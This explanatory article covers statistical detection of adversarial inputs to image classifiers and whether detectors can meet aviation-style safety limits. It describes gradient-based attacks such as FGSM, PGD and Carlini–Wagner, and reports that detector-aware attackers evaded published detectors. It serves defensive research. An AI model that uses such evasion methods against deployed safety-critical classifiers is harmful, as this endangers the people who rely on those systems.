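# Statistical detection of adversarial inputs to neural networks, and whether it can meet safety regulators' limits

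## Adversarial inputs, attackers and detectors

An adversarial input is an input to a neural network that someone has changed slightly so that the network gives it a wrong label. The change can be too faint for a person to see. In a standard example, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds a little carefully chosen noise. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and the term is still the usual one. Security specialists call these attacks evasion, one of the main categories in the taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for NIST, the US standards agency, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. More than a decade of work has not removed the problem. NIST warns that AI systems remain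 vulnerable, and researchers are still studying how widespread the weakness is, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

A detector checks each input and either accepts it or flags it as probably adversarial. Statistical detectors measure properties such as how other data spread out around the input, as the local intrinsic dimensionality detector does, or how often the network's label for it changes under random noise. Some have done very well in laboratory tests. Aircraft and other safety-critical systems are a harder case because their regulators set numerical limits on how often a failure may happen. Whether a detector can meet those limits depends a good deal on who the attacker is and which error rate is used.

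### How a classifier arrives at a label

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input $x$ is a row of numbers, one per pixel (three in a colour image), which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. Research on detectors often uses two small collections of images. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, including trucks and airplanes. Each is 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, so $x$ has 3,072 numbers.

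A neural network computes the label in stages, its layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations, and the next layer takes them as its input. At the end stands one number per label, the logits $Z(x)$, which the softmax function turns into positive numbers that add up to 1:

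$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

These are the confidence scores. The classifier's label, $C(x)$, is the one with the highest score.

Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how badly the network does (the loss is large when the correct label gets a low score). The training algorithm finds the direction of each adjustment from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight.

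Rejecting inputs with low confidence scores does not work as a way to detect adversarial inputs, because a classifier can be highly confident in a wrong label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered MNIST digits by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves them easy for people to read. Their classifier got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels.

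### When an input counts as adversarial

Take a genuine input $x$, meaning an ordinary, unaltered one, which the classifier labels correctly. A second input $x'$ is adversarial if it lies close to $x$ and gets a different label. With $\varepsilon$ for the largest distance that counts as close:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad C(x') \ne C(x)$$

A targeted attack has to produce a wrong label that the attacker picks in advance. In the original definition, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce the target label, with no fixed limit $\varepsilon$.

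Everything here hangs on how one measures distance, and two measures dominate. The maximum-change distance, $L_\infty$, is the largest change to any single number. The Euclidean distance, $L_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

The $L_\infty$ distance (the largest change to any one number) and the $L_2$ distance (Euclidean distance) can rank the same two alterations in opposite orders. Suppose an attacker shifts all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.03. The $L_\infty$ distance is then 0.03 and the $L_2$ distance about 1.66. If the attacker instead changes a single number from 0 to 1, both distances are 1. The second alteration is about 33 times as large as the first in $L_\infty$ distance but smaller in $L_2$ distance, so a result for one measure need not hold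 for the other.

Both measures are proxies for whether a person would notice the change, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that neither captures human perception perfectly. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, doubt that whether a change is noticeable matters much for security, because someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover or remove the sign. They think small changes matter more as a test of robustness, since a worn sensor also alters its readings slightly and this should not change the label.

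Goodfellow and colleagues use arithmetic to explain how such a small change can have an effect. Suppose a weighted sum inside a network has $n$ weights of average size $m$. An attacker who moves each input number by $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the whole sum by $\varepsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs, weights of average size 0.1 and shifts of 0.03, the sum moves by about 9.2. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Szegedy and colleagues found that a network still labelled about half of their digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but got every adversarial digit wrong at roughly a sixteenth of that distortion.

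### The attacks

Training computes how the loss changes with each weight in the network. Attackers use the same method to compute how the loss changes with each number in the input, then alter the input accordingly.

The fast gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step, usually by moving every pixel the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced the single step with many smaller ones and kept the total change within a fixed maximum. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) tests detectors against two versions of this basic iterative method, BIM. BIM-a stops as soon as the label flips, while BIM-b runs for a fixed number of steps, so it tends to end well past the boundary between the two labels.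 Projected gradient descent, PGD, is essentially the same procedure. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many random points near the original image and kept finding about equally damaging inputs. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

The saliency-map attack (JSMA) makes large changes to a few pixels, choosing those with the most influence on the label. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reports that it produced the attacker's chosen label on 97% of digits while altering about 4% of each image. Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, which papers on detectors call C&W or Opt, searches for the smallest change that makes the wrong label win, and has a setting for how decisively it should win.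 *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) introduces the elastic-net attack, also called EAD, which adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes (the $L_1$ distance) and so favours changing fewer pixels. With the penalty set to zero, it is the same as Carlini and Wagner's attack.

An attacker can sometimes fool a network through a camera, without feeding numbers directly into it. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone, without carefully controlling the lighting or angle. A large fraction of the photographs still fooled the classifier.

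### What the attacker knows

An attacker who is unaware of the detector builds adversarial inputs to fool the classifier alone. This is the easiest case for a detector. A detector-aware attacker knows the detector and searches for an input that both fools the classifier and gets past the detector.

A detector can perform far worse against an attacker who knows about it than against one who doesn't. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors, two of which relied on networks trained to recognise adversarial inputs. When the attacker was unaware of them, these two flagged 98.5% and 98% of adversarial MNIST digits. A detector-aware version of the same attack evaded both every time. The average $L_2$ distance from the genuine digit rose only slightly, from 2.05 to 2.26 for one detector and 2.31 for the other.

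The transfer attacker falls between these two. This attacker cannot inspect the target network, so they make adversarial inputs using a different network and try them on the target. This often works, but not reliably. When Szegedy and colleagues fed adversarial digits made for one network to others, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Chen and colleagues later tested elastic-net inputs made for an undefended digit classifier on one defended by a method called distillation, and nearly 99% of these attacks succeeded. A transfer attacker may or may not know that a detector exists. The one in Carlini and Wagner's study of detectors knows that it exists and how the designers trained it, but has no access to the trained detector and has to practise on a copy they make themselves.

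In a "white-box attack", the attacker can usually see inside the classifier but may not know that the detector exists. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) lists knowledge of the classifier and knowledge of the detector separately. A detector that withstands "white-box attacks" may have been tested only against attackers who didn't know about it.

### Detection and its alternatives

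A detector leaves the classifier as it is and tries to catch the inputs that would fool it. One can also try to build a classifier that is harder to fool. Mądry and colleagues posed this as a contest between two optimisers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$ that does the most damage to an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and the outer part picks the weights $\theta$ that keep the resulting loss $L$ low on average. In practice, this means training the network on attacks against itself. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way in 2017 still labelled only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks tested, compared with more than 89% for a similarly trained network for digits. Those figures are old, but they help explain why many researchers turned to detection.

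Formal verification tries to prove that a network is locally robust at an input $x_0$, meaning that every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$ gets the same label as $x_0$. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024), which presents a detector for aviation, describes verification tools as highly accurate but says they scale poorly to large networks, need access to the network's insides, and work only for certain designs. A proof of local robustness also doesn't show that the label is correct. If $x_0$ is itself adversarial, the proof shows only that nearby inputs get the same wrong label. Statistical detectors scale far better, but instead of a proof they provide an error rate measured on particular inputs under particular attacks.

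A system must also respond to the inputs it flags. The simplest policy is rejection, where the system gives no label. That may be acceptable for a photo archive, but a car that can't label a road sign must still decide how to drive. A system may therefore fall back on a second sensor, for example, or a cautious default action. It may also pass the input to a person, as Katz and colleagues propose, so that experts can concentrate on the few doubtful cases. Serban and colleagues point out that safety is a property of the whole system. If a bank employee double-checks each credit decision, an algorithm that adversarial inputs can fool may still be safe to use. Likewise, a good detector does little for a system that has no safe way to respond to a flag, or too little time to respond.

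### Misses, false alarms and AUC

Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score reaches a threshold. The miss rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that it flags. Many papers report adversarial recall, which is one minus the miss rate, and genuine recall, which is one minus the false alarm rate. The meaning of "false positive" differs between papers. Carlini and Wagner use it for a genuine input that the detector flags. Katz and colleagues use it for a miss, because their null hypothesis is that the input is adversarial.

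The table shows how a hypothetical detector scores 100 genuine and 100 adversarial inputs on a scale of 1 to 5. The last two columns show the error rates if the detector flags every input with that row's score or higher.

| Score | Genuine inputs | Adversarial inputs | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 4 | 30 | 5% | 10% |
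| 4 | 1 | 35 | 1% | 40% |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 0% | 75% |

An operator who can tolerate one false alarm per hundred genuine inputs must set the threshold at 4, which lets through 40 of the 100 adversarial inputs. If a camera delivers ten images a second, even that rate means a false alarm every ten seconds. Lowering the threshold to 3 cuts the misses to 10 but produces a false alarm every two seconds. The trade-off can be far worse for real detectors. Carlini and Wagner found that, on CIFAR-10, the two detectors that had done well on digits caught 70% of adversarial inputs only at a false alarm rate of 40%, even though the attacker was unaware of them.

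The most common summary measure, the AUC ("area under the curve"), does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. The table contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. The adversarial input scores higher in 9,455 of them and ties in 435, so the AUC is (9,455 + 217.5) / 10,000, or 96.7%. Despite this excellent AUC, the detector misses 40% of attacks when the threshold is 4.

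A detector can have a high AUC and still miss every attack when its threshold is set to avoid false alarms. Suppose 99 genuine inputs score below every adversarial input and one genuine input scores above them all. The AUC is 99%, but a threshold high enough to avoid any false alarm on these inputs would let every adversarial input through. Ma and colleagues report the main results of their local intrinsic dimensionality detector as AUC, many of them above 95%. Readers cannot work out from those figures alone how many attacks the detector would miss at a threshold an operator could accept.

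## What "the probability that an input is adversarial" can mean

Researchers use "the probability that an input is adversarial", or a similar phrase, for three different numbers. The posterior probability is the chance that someone attacked this input, given what the detector measured. The detector's score is the number a trained detector computes for the input. It is often between 0 and 1, so it looks like a probability. The label-flip rate is the share of random points near the input to which the network gives a different label. For the same input, these numbers can differ by many orders of magnitude.

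Katz and colleagues group several methods as ways to evaluate the probability that a network misclassifies a specific input. One is the detector of Ma and colleagues, a classifier trained on estimates of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Its score estimates a posterior probability, but for the mix of inputs in its training set, which may be very different from the mix a deployed system receives. Other methods in the group draw random points near an input and estimate how often the label flips, which does not involve an attacker.

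### The posterior probability and the attack rate

When a detector flags an input, the operator wants to know the posterior. Write $A$ for "the input is adversarial", $G$ for "the input is genuine" and $F$ for "the detector flags it". The probability that an input is both adversarial and flagged equals $P(A)\,P(F \mid A)$, and it also equals $P(F)\,P(A \mid F)$. Setting the two equal and dividing by $P(F)$ gives Bayes' rule. Since every flagged input is either adversarial or genuine, $P(F)$ splits into two parts:

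$$P(A \mid F) = \frac{P(A)\,P(F \mid A)}{P(A)\,P(F \mid A) + P(G)\,P(F \mid G)}$$

Here $P(F \mid A)$ is the adversarial recall and $P(F \mid G)$ is the false alarm rate. $P(A)$ is the attack rate, which statisticians call the prior or base rate.

In one of Katz and colleagues' tests, on images that a network labelled as frogs, their detector flagged 97% of the adversarial inputs and wrongly flagged 9% of the genuine ones. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is adversarial. Out of a million inputs, the detector would flag 97 of the 100 adversarial inputs and 89,991 of the 999,900 genuine ones. Only 97 of the 90,088 flagged inputs, or about 0.1%, would be adversarial.

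The next table repeats the calculation for other attack rates.

| Attack rate | Share of flagged inputs that are adversarial | Share of accepted inputs that are adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91.5% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 54% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.000003% |

Katz and colleagues also report precision, the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial. Their formula divides the adversarial recall by the sum of the adversarial recall and the false alarm rate, which is correct only if adversarial and genuine inputs are equally common. The formula gives the top row of the table.

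A flag that is wrong 99.9% of the time can still be worth acting on. At one attack per 10,000 inputs, the detector raises about 930 false alarms for each attack it catches. If a missed attack does more than 930 times as much harm as a false alarm, which could easily be true in aviation, the operator does better to treat every flagged input as an attack. But the operator then needs a safe response to 9% of all inputs, which is nearly one image every second for a camera that takes ten images a second.

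Security specialists met this problem earlier, in software that detects break-ins to computer systems. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. Even if a detector caught all 20, it would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, and he expected staff to learn quickly to ignore the alarms. Progress since then has been slow. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports false alarm rates of around 1 in 100 for most machine-learning intrusion detectors, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000.

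An operator may also have no stable attack rate to put into Bayes' rule. Doctors can survey the prevalence of a disease, but an attacker decides when and how often to attack, and can leave a system alone for a year and then send it thousands of adversarial inputs in an hour. The operator can guess a rate, but the table shows how heavily the answer depends on the guess, and Axelsson acknowledged that his base rates were subjective. Attackers also choose their method, so the adversarial recall isn't fixed either. That leaves the false alarm rate, which the operator can measure on ordinary traffic.

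Some designers therefore set the threshold using genuine inputs alone. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) picks a threshold that no more than 5% of genuine inputs exceed, because real inputs are mostly harmless and a detector with many false alarms would be useless for many security tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does the same for models that handle both images and text, using a false alarm rate of 2% as an example. This limits false alarms, but the posterior probability that a flagged input is adversarial remains unknown and may be very low. With a false alarm rate of 2% and one attack per 10,000 inputs, only about 0.5% of flagged inputs would be adversarial, even if the detector caught every attack.

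### What a trained detector's score estimates

Ma and colleagues' detector uses logistic regression. It multiplies each layer's LID estimate by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes this score towards the share of adversarial inputs among training inputs with similar LID estimates. If the model fits well, the score is the posterior probability that an input is adversarial, provided attacks are as common as in the training set. Ma and colleagues trained on equal numbers of normal, noisy and adversarial images, so this means one input in three is adversarial.

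Converting the score to a different attack rate is easiest with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite. With $z$ for the detector's measurements, Bayes' rule becomes:

$$\frac{P(A \mid z)}{P(G \mid z)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(G)} \times \frac{p(z \mid A)}{p(z \mid G)}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often adversarial and genuine inputs produce these measurements. It does not depend on the attack rate. To convert a score to a posterior probability in deployment, one divides the score's odds by the odds of an attack in the training set (1 to 2) and multiplies by the odds of an attack in deployment. At one attack per 10,000 inputs, the deployment odds are 1 to 9,999, so the conversion reduces the score's odds by a factor of about 5,000. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to a posterior of 0.18%, and a score of 0.99 to 1.9%. The score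 must pass 0.9998 before an attack is more likely than not.

Even this correction assumes that the attacker uses the attack from the training set, and that genuine inputs in deployment resemble the training set's non-adversarial images, half of which had added noise. The correction doesn't change how the detector ranks inputs, so the AUC is the same at every attack rate. The AUC is therefore convenient for comparing detectors, but it can't show how many flagged inputs will be adversarial.

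### Detection as a hypothesis test

Statisticians can assess a detector without knowing the attack rate by treating detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, $H_0$, stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough, in which case the test rejects it in favour of the alternative, $H_1$. The test computes a number $h$ from the measurements and rejects $H_0$ if $h$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. It can go wrong in two ways:

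$$\alpha = P(h > \tau \mid H_0) \qquad \beta = P(h \le \tau \mid H_1)$$

Rejecting a true null hypothesis $H_0$ is a type I error, with probability $\alpha$. Failing to reject a false one is a type II error, with probability $\beta$. The power of the test is $1-\beta$, the probability that it rejects $H_0$ when $H_0$ is false.

Raising the threshold lowers $\alpha$ and raises $\beta$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best available trade-off: for a given $\alpha$, no test has more power than one that uses the likelihood ratio as $h$:

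$$h(z) = \frac{p(z \mid H_1)}{p(z \mid H_0)}$$

Rejecting $H_0$ whenever the measurements equal some value $z$ adds $p(z \mid H_0)$ to the false positive rate, which can be at most $\alpha$, and $p(z \mid H_1)$ to the power. To get the most power within that limit, a test should reject first at the values with the highest likelihood ratio, $p(z \mid H_1)/p(z \mid H_0)$. For example, take the hypothetical detector from the previous section, which scored inputs from 1 to 5, and let $H_0$ be that the input is genuine. A score of 4 was 35 times as common among adversarial inputs as among genuine ones, a score of 3 was 7.5 times as common, and a score of 2 was about half as common. Since the ratio rises with the score, no rule based only on those scores can do better than flagging every input that scores above a threshold.

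The lemma requires an exact probability distribution under each hypothesis. For genuine inputs, an operator can approximate one by collecting ordinary data. Adversarial inputs have no single distribution, because each attack can produce a different one. Katz and colleagues, who invoke the lemma, also say that current statistical tools cannot determine how adversarial inputs are distributed. A test built from examples of one attack may be the best possible test for that attack but still perform poorly against another.

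Authors also choose opposite null hypotheses, so "false positive" means a false alarm in some papers and a miss in others. The table compares Katz and colleagues' choice with the one implied by *RAID* (2020), which presents another detector. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) tests the network's behaviour around an input rather than whether the input is adversarial.

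| Work | Null hypothesis | Type I error, or false positive | Type II error, or false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RAID* | The input is genuine (implied) | False alarm | Miss |
| Katz and colleagues | The input is adversarial | Miss | False alarm |
| Tit and colleagues | The label-flip rate near the input exceeds a set limit | Certifying the network although the rate is too high | Refusing to certify although the rate is low enough |

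By convention, a tester first fixes an acceptable $\alpha$ and then minimizes $\beta$. Katz and colleagues' choice of null hypothesis therefore suits aviation, because it lets the tester directly limit the rate of misses, the more dangerous error. But guaranteeing a miss rate requires knowing the distribution of adversarial inputs, which nobody does. A guarantee is much easier to get with the opposite null hypothesis, but it covers only false alarms.

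### The label-flip rate

The label-flip rate describes how the network behaves around a point. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, define its complement, probabilistic local robustness, as the chance that a random point near $x_0$ keeps the label of $x_0$. In its simplest form:

$$\mathrm{plr}_\varepsilon(x_0) = P\big[\,C(x) = C(x_0)\,\big], \quad x \text{ drawn uniformly from } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

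The label-flip rate is $1 - \mathrm{plr}_\varepsilon(x_0)$. Levy and Katz's version ignores a flip if the network's confidence in the new label is below a chosen level. They reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator about such uncertain answers anyway.

The measure was intended for accidents such as a scratched camera lens or a disrupted transmission, under the explicit assumption that no malicious attacker is involved. For accidents that resemble the random noise in the definition, the label-flip rate is the right quantity because it is the chance that the noise changes the label.

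The label-flip rate, which is how often random noise changes the network's label for an input, is a poor substitute for the posterior probability that the input is adversarial. An unaltered photograph may have a high label-flip rate because it lies near the network's boundary between "cat" and "dog". An adversarial input can have a low rate if the attacker pushes it well past the boundary between two labels, where random noise rarely changes the label back.

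### Random noise and the worst-case change

An input can have a label-flip rate near zero and still have an adversarial input nearby. A linear classifier is the simplest illustration. It takes the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, multiplies each by a weight of size $m$ (positive or negative), adds up the results and picks one of two labels depending on whether the sum is above zero. An attacker who may change each number by up to $\varepsilon$ can move the sum by $3072\,m\varepsilon$, by the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues.

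Now let random noise change each number by an amount drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Each change has variance $\varepsilon^2/3$. The variances of independent changes add up, so the standard deviation of the sum is

$$m\varepsilon\sqrt{3072/3} = 32\,m\varepsilon$$

The worst-case change therefore moves the sum $3072/32 = 96$ times as far as one standard deviation of the noise, although the change and the noise are both held to the same maximum per number.

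Suppose the sum for an image lies ten of these standard deviations from zero. The chance that a random draw flips the label is below $10^{-22}$, so no realistic amount of random sampling would find a flip. But an attacker can flip the label with only 10/96, or about a tenth, of the allowed change.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers, random noise must be larger than the worst-case change by a factor of order $\sqrt{d}$ to have a given chance of changing the label, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the result to other ways of measuring distance, including the largest change to any single value, and to networks whose boundary between labels is nearly flat close to the input. Their experiments on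 image networks agreed well with the predictions. The factor also depends on the classifier's weights. If a classifier relies on a single pixel, an attacker who may change each value by up to $\varepsilon$ has almost no advantage over random noise of the same maximum size. Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied an intermediate case, in which the attacker finds the worst change within a randomly chosen set of directions. As that set grows, their bounds move from the random case to the worst case.

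### Estimating very small label-flip rates

The obvious way to measure a label-flip rate is to draw random points and count the flips. If no label flips in 1,000 draws, we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Estimating a rate of $10^{-9}$ to within about 10% takes roughly $10^{11}$ draws.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used a technique called multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. It needs a measure of how close each point $x$ is to a flip. For a classifier, this is the highest logit of any other label minus the logit of the original label $c$:

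$$s(x) = \max_{i \ne c} Z(x)_i - Z(x)_c$$

The label has flipped once $s(x)$ reaches zero. The method starts with, say, 10,000 random points near the input and finds the value of $s$ that the top tenth of them reach. It replaces the other points with copies of that top tenth. Each copy then takes many small random steps, and the method cancels any step that would take it back below that value. This yields 10,000 new points, all closer to a flip, and the process repeats. Each round multiplies the estimated flip rate by one tenth, so a flip rate of $10^{-9}$ takes about nine rounds. If the estimate falls below a preset minimum, the method stops and returns zero.

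Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that, of 500 properties of this network, 172 could fail and 328 could not. Splitting found failures for all 172 and correctly reported a failure probability of zero for the rest. Plain sampling with $10^{10}$ draws missed eight of the rarest failures and took about three minutes per property, while a typical splitting run took three seconds. Splitting also worked on an image network with about two million weights.

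Tit and colleagues turned splitting into the hypothesis test listed above. The user picks a critical flip rate $p_c$, and the test certifies the network around an input if the rate appears to be lower. The test keeps few points, often just two. In each round, it removes the point furthest from a flip, replaces it with a copy of one of the remaining points, and moves the copy a few dozen random steps. If every point has flipped, the test stops without certifying the network. If at least one point has not flipped after a fixed number of rounds, it certifies the network. The number of rounds depends on $\alpha$, the accepted chance of wrongly certifying a network whose flip rate exceeds $p_c$. This guarantee is exact only if each replacement is independent of the remaining points, which a finite number of random steps only approximates.

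The computation required grows with the logarithm of $1/p_c$. With two points and $\alpha$ at 1%, the test takes at most 64 rounds for a critical rate of $10^{-10}$ and 167 for $10^{-30}$. Plain sampling would take $10^{20}$ times as much computation for the second rate as for the first. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the test took an average of about 1,000 to 1,500 runs of the network per image at a critical rate of $10^{-15}$.

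*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) sped up the estimation by using gradients to steer the random steps towards a flip. On a linear model, where the true rate was known, this method was clearly more accurate than the older ones for the same amount of computing when that rate was $10^{-12}$. Its advantage was smaller at $10^{-6}$.

These rates are per random draw around one input, so converting them to failures per hour, to compare them with the similarly tiny probabilities in aviation rules, takes further assumptions. The rates also don't account for an attacker. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that with an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are, and that their method can miss failures that occupy too small a region.

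Tit and colleagues' 2021 experiments on networks for aircraft collision avoidance include an example of this. They compared their test with an exact verification method on 225 combinations of a network and a safety property. Their test certified all 107 cases that the exact method certified, but also nine that the exact method rejected. Tit and colleagues count these nine as errors and attribute them to a critical rate that was still too high, even at $10^{-50}$.

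## Statistical signs of an attack in batches, densities and internal activity

Many statistical detectors compare an input with data that the operator already trusts, instead of measuring a label-flip rate. They may compare the pixels, the network's activations, or how activity passes from one layer to the next. The detectors of 2017 to 2019 are now mainly of historical interest, but newer ones build on their ideas and share some of their weaknesses.

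### Testing a whole batch

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial inputs, as a group, must follow a different probability distribution from the training data, because a classifier would otherwise label them correctly. The argument is a little loose, since classifiers also mislabel some genuine inputs, but its conclusion can be tested.

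Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Take a batch of $n$ inputs $x_i$, a batch of $m$ inputs $y_j$, and any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. If both batches come from the same distribution, the average of $f$ should be about the same in each. The MMD is the largest gap that any function in a chosen class $\mathcal{F}$ can produce:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} f(y_j) \right)$$

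Nobody has to search through the functions one by one. For the usual class of smooth functions, the answer depends only on how similar the inputs are to each other, as measured by a Gaussian kernel $k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\sigma^2}$. The kernel is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

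The first two terms are the average similarities within each batch, and the last is twice the average similarity between the batches. If the batches are interchangeable, the terms nearly cancel.

Two genuine batches also differ slightly by chance. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much by resampling their data 10,000 times. They rejected the hypothesis that two batches came from the same distribution if chance would produce an MMD that large less than 5% of the time. They ran each test on 200 random batches and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 tests rejected the hypothesis. On MNIST digits, confident detection required batches of 50 inputs for the fast gradient method and 100 for the saliency-map attack. Batches of 10 were enough for an attack on a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. An attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per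 digit went undetected even in batches of 500. Genuine batches passed about 95% of the time, as expected with a 5% threshold.

The suspect batches in these tests were entirely adversarial, so the results are better than an operator could expect in practice. If only a tenth of a batch is adversarial, the underlying discrepancy is a tenth as large. Because chance fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the batch size, the test then needs roughly 100 times as many inputs, or about 5,000 where 50 were enough before. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a batch of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of containing any.

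A batch test also cannot clear a single input, because one input gives very little evidence of which distribution it came from. When the test rejects a batch, the operator doesn't know which inputs to discard, and a batch that passes may still contain an attack. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unacceptable in security-critical applications. They tried the kernel test and other simple outlier tests on single inputs, and found that many of these tests worked poorly on high-dimensional data.

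The test also reacts to harmless changes. The MMD between the original training and test digits was 0.105. It rose to 0.281 for a mild fast-gradient attack and to 0.306 for mirrored digits.

Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an extra label for adversarial inputs and trained it on examples of them, so that it could judge inputs individually. On MNIST it caught more than 99% of fast-gradient inputs and 84% of saliency-map inputs. Its accuracy on genuine digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The network has to learn from particular attacks, however, so this is no longer a test against the training distribution.

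### Kernel density and dropout

An MNIST digit consists of 784 numbers, but most combinations of 784 numbers look like static. Real sevens differ in slant, thickness and a few other respects, so they occupy something like a thin, curved sheet in the space of all possible images. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold. Machine learning relies on what Serban and colleagues call the manifold assumption, which holds that most of the space contains no valid inputs and that the interesting ones lie on a collection of manifolds.

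Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that an attack pushes an input off the manifold, because it changes the numbers without meaningfully changing the picture. Their first measure estimates how densely training data surround the input. Let $t$ be the label that the classifier gives to $x$, let $X_t$ be the training inputs with that label, and let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer:

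$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} e^{-\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2}$$

A training input with similar activations adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a very different one adds almost nothing. A low total means the input being tested does not resemble training inputs with the same label. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how close activations must be to count as similar. A bandwidth that is too small leaves gaps in the estimate between training points, while one that is too large smooths over real differences.

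Feinman and colleagues followed a few digits through each step of the basic iterative method. The density for the original label fell, the density for the wrong label rose, and the two usually crossed around when the classifier changed its answer. This supports using density to detect attacks, but it also shows a weakness, because an attack that ends very close to the wrong label's manifold produces an input with an ordinary density.

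Their second measure was meant to catch such cases. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each step. Feinman and colleagues left it on after training and ran each input through the network $T = 50$ times. With $\hat{y}_t$ for the list of confidence scores from run $t$, the uncertainty is the total variance of the scores:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \hat{y}_t^{\top}\hat{y}_t - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \hat{y}_t\right)^{\!\top}\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \hat{y}_t\right)$$

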